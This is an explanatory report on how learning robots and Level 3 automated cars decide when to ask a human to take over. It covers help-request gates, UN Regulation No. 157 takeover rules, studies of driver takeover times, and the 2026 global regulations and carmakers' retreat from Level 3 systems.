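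Both approaches need failed runs, and the training set contained 188 of them. Failed runs are easy to collect in a simulator but could be expensive or dangerous to collect with a real robot.

Huang and colleagues use fewer failures. They score how well successful demonstrations cover the robot's current state, then use a small set of successes and failures to convert the score into a probability of success. In simulation, calling an expert when this probability was low produced more successes than never calling one. But the method assumes that states common in successful demonstrations are more likely to lead to success, so the score will still be favourable if the policy fails in such a state.

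Zollo and Zemel tried a remedy that needs no examples of failure. They reworded each instruction 20 times and averaged the model's confidence over the versions. For OpenVLA, this reduced the gap between confidence and actual success by up to about 40%. Averaging corrects for sensitivity to wording, but it cannot add information missing from the camera image.

#### Letting the human step in as well

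A person can correct a mistake the gate missed, as the teacher did in Chernova and Veloso's highway test, but has to keep watching the robot to do so. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study rated how hard they had to concentrate on a scale from 1 to 5. Two human-gated methods scored 4.5 and 4.7, while AGSA and another robot-gated method scored 1.6 and 2.0.

Having a person watch the learner did not prevent every mistake either. Safety cost measures collisions and departures from the road. Over 20,000 training steps, it was 63 and 64 for the human-gated methods, compared with 51 for AGSA and 55 for EnsembleDAgger. Practised supervisors might do better, because the participants had little or no experience with the simulator and the researchers added random delays and changes of speed.

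#### Checking at random

Random checks like ASkDAgger's do not depend on the request signal, so they can reveal errors that every member of an ensemble shares. They can also be used to estimate how many times the gate fails to request help when it should. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans without requesting help, and an expert checks 100 of them at random and finds five mistakes. The best estimate is 50 mistakes across the 1,000 plans, although the true number could be from about 16 to 113.

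Random checks are better at finding repeated mistakes than at preventing individual ones. If a robot makes the same mistake in every run and an expert checks 10% of runs, the expert has a 90% chance of finding it within 22 runs, but the robot may fail many times before then.

#### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures if the signal rises at least slightly before them. FIPER's more sensitive setting caught more failures but more than doubled the rate of false alarms. If the signal is no better than chance, like OpenVLA's unadjusted confidence, a threshold that catches 90% of failures will also interrupt about 90% of successful runs.

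Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, warn that frequent or badly timed requests increase the operator's workload and make the team less efficient, while late ones can lead to irreversible failures. They trained a request policy on how helpful past interventions had been and how much progress the robot had made alone, rather than simply lowering a threshold. The policy reduced unnecessary alerts and supported novice operators better without making experts perform worse.

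The threshold can also change during a task. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with a simulated robot placing a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if it was close to an object and its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one run, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. In another, confidence fell below the threshold during a grasp, but the robot went on to succeed. They present the rule only as an illustration and have not tested using it to stop the robot.

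#### Staging rare events

Recorded demonstrations cannot show how a robot will behave in situations they do not contain. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) gives an example from tests on a low-cost arm, where the most common failure was that the arm never left its starting position. This happened in 96% of runs with one type of policy and 47% with another. Demonstrations held back for testing could not reveal the problem, because the human demonstrator always moved the arm. A novelty gate would probably miss it too, since every demonstration includes the starting position.

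Running the policies on the robot exposed the fault. Removing the idle period at the start of the training recordings raised the worst-affected policy type's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70.

A designer can test the gate on a rare event by creating that event in a simulator. If a car ahead turns suddenly once in every 1,000 drives, observing 59 such turns would take about 59,000 ordinary drives, but a simulator can produce them in 59. If the gate requests help in time in all 59 simulated turns, its miss rate for that kind of turn is probably below 5%, provided they resemble real ones.

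Staged failures can damage a physical robot or endanger people nearby. Godwin suggested using recordings of supervised attempts, simulated failures checked against real observations, and cautious rules for stopping a physical test, but did not test these precautions. Designers can stage only the failures they think of, so they still need random checks in ordinary use to find others.

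## Takeover requests to drivers of automated cars

A few production cars have been able to drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. When such a car reaches a limit, it asks the driver to take over. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this conditional automation, or Level 3 on its scale.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a request. Level 2 therefore resembles human gating, and the driver has much the same job as the expert in HG-DAgger's test car. Level 3 is closer to robot gating, since the driver can look away until the car requests a takeover. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the car has to be able to stop safely without help from anyone inside, although remote staff may assist.

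Bocharov (2021) describes two main risks at Level 2. A poor system needs constant correction to prevent a catastrophe, while a good one needs so little that the driver stops supervising properly. Level 3 removes the duty to supervise, but the driver then has to take over in traffic they have not been following.

Level 3 cars and interactive imitation learning both face the problem of handing control to a human, but the cars do not need to learn from what the human does. A driver who takes over keeps the car safe on that journey, and the manufacturer need not record the steering or retrain anything. UN rules require an event recorder, but it only has to store what happened, why, when and under which software version. A learner could not imitate the driver from those records without camera images and steering angles as well.

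### What happens during a request

The most detailed rules on takeovers are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). They cover cars that keep to their lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the current series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. A request goes through these steps:

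1. The car detects a limit. If it knows about the limit in advance, as with a motorway exit, it has to ask early enough to stop before that point should the driver do nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it asks as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car alerts the driver with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also shuts off films and other entertainment on its own screens. It keeps driving and may slow down.
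3. Within four seconds, the alert has to become more insistent. From then on it must include vibration, unless the car is standing still.
4. The driver looks up, takes hold of the wheel and works out what is going on. The system switches off once it detects the driver's grip and confirms that the driver is attentive. Looking at the road or the mirrors is enough. The driver can also override the system with the steering wheel or pedals.
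5. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights, slows down and stops. It should choose the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.

After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately. The driver can still take control while the car is slowing. Once the manoeuvre has ended, the driver cannot turn the system back on until they restart the car.

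The driver has at least ten seconds to respond, but the regulation sets no deadline for starting the manoeuvre. The check in step 4 also doesn't test whether the driver understands why the car issued the request, which is the hardest part of the takeover. A driver can hold the wheel and face the road without yet knowing the reason.

Later supplements do not appear to have changed this timing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists four supplements up to 2025, on subjects such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and none of their summaries mentions takeover times.

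### How far the car travels

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, one of the first Level 3 systems on sale, could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany. At that speed a car covers about 26.4 metres every second.

| Time | Distance at 95 km/h | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 26 m | Advance warning in SafeDAgger's extra run |
| 3 seconds | 79 m | Roughly the average takeover time in experiments |
| 10 seconds | 264 m | Earliest start of a minimum-risk manoeuvre |

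SafeDAgger's one-second warning went to a program that could take over at once, and Zhang and Cho set up their simulated car for speeds below 50 mph (about 80 km/h). A human driver reading a magazine at 95 km/h would probably still be looking up after one second, when the car would have travelled 26 metres.

At 95 km/h, a gate that gave ten seconds' notice would have to predict trouble 264 metres away, which may be further than the car can detect. For a car with that top speed, the United Nations rules imply a minimum forward detection range of 82.5 metres, halfway between the values for 90 and 100 km/h. The car covers that distance in 3.1 seconds.

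The ten-second period therefore cannot protect against an obstacle that first appears at the edge of this range, and the car has to respond without the driver's help. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs about 70 metres to stop from 95 km/h, so it can stop in time if it reacts quickly. The regulation requires it to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle, and to brake harder or swerve if a collision is imminent.

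A car can request a takeover earlier when the limit is planned, such as a motorway exit. Suppose the car holds 95 km/h for ten seconds after the request and then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation normally recommends for a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It travels 264 metres before braking and 87 metres while braking, so it must request the takeover at least 351 metres before the exit.

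### How long drivers take

In much of the early research, drivers had an urgent reason to respond. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take Over!*, tested 32 people in a driving simulator at 120 km/h. The car asked them to take over five or seven seconds before it reached an accident blocking the lane. With five seconds, participants acted sooner but drove worse, checking their mirrors less and braking harder. A driver who takes over quickly may therefore have skipped a check rather than been well prepared.

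Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They first reviewed 25 earlier papers, in which drivers responded in about 3 seconds and had an average of 6.4 seconds before the car reached its limit. They then asked 26 people to take over in a motorway simulation with no obstacle ahead and no deadline.

| What the driver was doing | Median takeover time | Fastest | Slowest |
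|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 4.6 s | 2.0 s | 25.8 s |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 3.2 s | 21.0 s |

Under UN rules, a car may begin to stop ten seconds after it asks the driver to take over. The slowest drivers took more than twice that long. They had no reason to hurry, and a more insistent alert would probably have made them faster. Still, a car that allowed only three seconds, the average from the earlier papers, would have asked most of these drivers too late.

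*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Across 520 group averages from these studies, the mean takeover time was 2.7 seconds, and the range was from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Times varied more within groups that had a longer average, so conditions that delay a typical driver also tend to produce some very late responses.

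The effect of practice suggests that experiments may underestimate delays in ordinary use. A participant may get several requests in an hour and knows they are being studied, while the owner of a reliable car could go weeks without a request.

Simulators also differ from roads. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla Model S on a public motorway. The drivers on the road generally resumed control faster, but the pattern of times was similar. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system whose driver has to watch the road, so this comparison is better evidence about the mechanics of taking over than about drivers who have looked away.

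### Holding the wheel and driving well

Takeover time is usually measured until the driver first steers, brakes or switches the system off, but regaining full attention can take much longer. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) studied this in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads*. Thirty participants rode in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden person, and each received four requests to take over.

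When a request came, participants tended to look first at the instrument display rather than the road. More than 15 seconds passed before they watched the road ahead as much as they did in ordinary driving. At 95 km/h, a car travels nearly 400 metres in 15 seconds. A display that explains the request may help the driver understand it, but it also draws their eyes away from the traffic.

Steering can take even longer to settle. In a simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, in which time a car at 95 km/h travels about a kilometre. Unsteady steering leaves less margin in a bend or beside a lorry, though it is not necessarily dangerous on an empty, straight motorway.

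In *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) measured both how quickly drivers took over and how well they then drove. The 79 participants wrote an email, read the news or watched a video in a simulator before taking over. These activities hardly affected how soon they put their hands back on the wheel, but those who had been reading or watching then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. Drivers seem to return their hands to the wheel almost automatically but take longer to understand the situation.

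Some UN rules account for the possibility that a driver takes over poorly. After the driver resumes control, the car may keep helping a little with the steering and gradually withdraw that help. If the driver's input would cause an imminent collision, the car may weaken or block it. In most of the robot experiments, by contrast, the expert's action goes straight to the robot.

These results would also matter to a manufacturer that did want to train a policy on takeovers. The driver's first few seconds of steering might be among the worst examples to copy, even though they come from situations where the car needed help.

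### Side tasks, drowsiness and alerts

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly if they had been using a hand-held device or doing something that required looking away from the road. A driver with a phone has to put it down as well as look up. The UN rule that requires entertainment to be shut off applies only to the car's own screens, not to a phone or a book.

The same analysis found that drivers responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to a purely visual alert. This supports the UN requirement to combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, since a driver looking at a phone could easily miss a symbol on the dashboard.

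Drivers with nothing to do can also become tired. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the Automated Wheel*, tested 60 drivers, some of them short of sleep, in a simulator. In the automated car, drivers' faces showed signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Among people who drove manually, only those short of sleep showed similar signs, and it took about 40 minutes. Several drivers of the automated car closed their eyes for long periods.

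When the car asked them to take over, sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for other drivers. The sleep-deprived drivers' times also varied more than twice as much. A moderately absorbing side task might therefore keep drivers alert, even though it makes them look up later.

The car has to check that the driver can take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Under United Nations rules, the driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it has to request a takeover. It also requests a takeover if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

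Suppose a driver falls asleep just after passing two checks. The car could drive for up to 45 seconds before it had to request a takeover, and then for at least another ten before it began to stop. At 95 km/h, it would travel about 1.45 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is acceptable unless the car meets a situation it cannot handle safely while the driver is asleep, which would be dangerous. Manufacturers may set shorter times, and the car may classify the driver as unavailable at any moment.

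### Failures that come without an alert

All of these safeguards depend on the car detecting that it has a problem. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver, and to check itself continuously for failures and reduced sensor range. These checks can find a broken camera, but they may not help if the camera works and the software mistakes an obstacle for a shadow with high confidence. The car could then fail to request a takeover, a problem that also affects robot-gated learners.

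At Level 2, the driver is supposed to catch these errors. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers do. On a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour, then failed to react to a rubbish bag or a stationary car in its path. Although the researchers had told participants about the system's limits, 21 of them (28%) hit the object.

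Many of the drivers who crashed were looking at the object and had their hands on the wheel. Reminders to supervise kept drivers looking at the road but did not prevent the crashes, apparently because some drivers expected the car to react. A check of gaze and grip, like the one used in a Level 3 takeover, would have classed these drivers as ready.

The experiment cannot give a crash rate for Level 3, where the driver has no duty to watch and may not see the object at all. A driver who is looking away is unlikely to notice a failure that triggers no alert, so the car needs other protection. The UN rules require the car to keep trying to avoid a collision even in conditions beyond those specified for its tests, and do not allow it to simply switch itself off. Under the same rules, a single perception error should not lead to a hazard, and manufacturers have to show how their design achieves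 this.

### Rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations cover more than lane keeping on motorways. The forum adopted matching rules under two international agreements because some countries, including the United States and China, have not joined the older one.

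Regulation No. 185, the version for members of the older agreement, was not yet in force in early December 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave members six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

The new approach relies less on fixed tests with pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), manufacturers need a safety management system, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough) and a way of monitoring cars in use. Monitoring could be particularly useful for takeovers because it can include tired or inexperienced drivers who seldom appear in experiments.

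GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal, prepared for the June vote, to exempt a lane-keeping system from the older Regulation No. 157 if it already has approval under the new regulation. The ten-second minimum in No. 157 would then no longer apply to it automatically.

The parallel rules do not immediately become law in the United States. NHTSA, the country's road-safety regulator, explains in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each country has to start its own process for adopting some or all of them. A country that decides it cannot do so has to explain why. The draft NHTSA sought comments on in January 2026 includes requirements for safe interaction between the car and its user.

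*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) sets separate rules for Level 2 cars, whose systems it calls "driver control assistance systems".

### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the two carmakers that sold Level 3 systems in Germany, have both retreated from them. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in March 2024 for an extra €6,000. It worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, so in practice drivers could use it mainly in traffic jams. BMW planned to drop the system when it updated the 7 Series in late April 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) adds that the technology was expensive for the few situations in which drivers could use it.

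Mercedes launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the company "temporarily scrapped" it in January 2026, when it was the only eyes-off system for private cars in the United States. The updated S-Class sold in the United States instead has a more capable Level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a new Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the maximum under UN Regulation No. 157.

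Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's limit to 95 km/h in Germany, but S&P Global (2026) still expected the company to leave the system out of that year's updates of the S-Class and the electric EQS. S&P Global attributes customers' disappointment with Level 3 in Germany to limited usefulness and frequent deactivation. A system that works only in narrow conditions has to keep handing control back, so the driver gets little uninterrupted time for anything else. Another carmaker, Stellantis, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

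Other companies still plan to sell Level 3 cars. Volkswagen's Chinese division has a permit to test one in Hefei and aims to start deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors will introduce a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). The company plans to extend the system to large petrol SUVs and pickups, and later to smaller models, but has not given dates.
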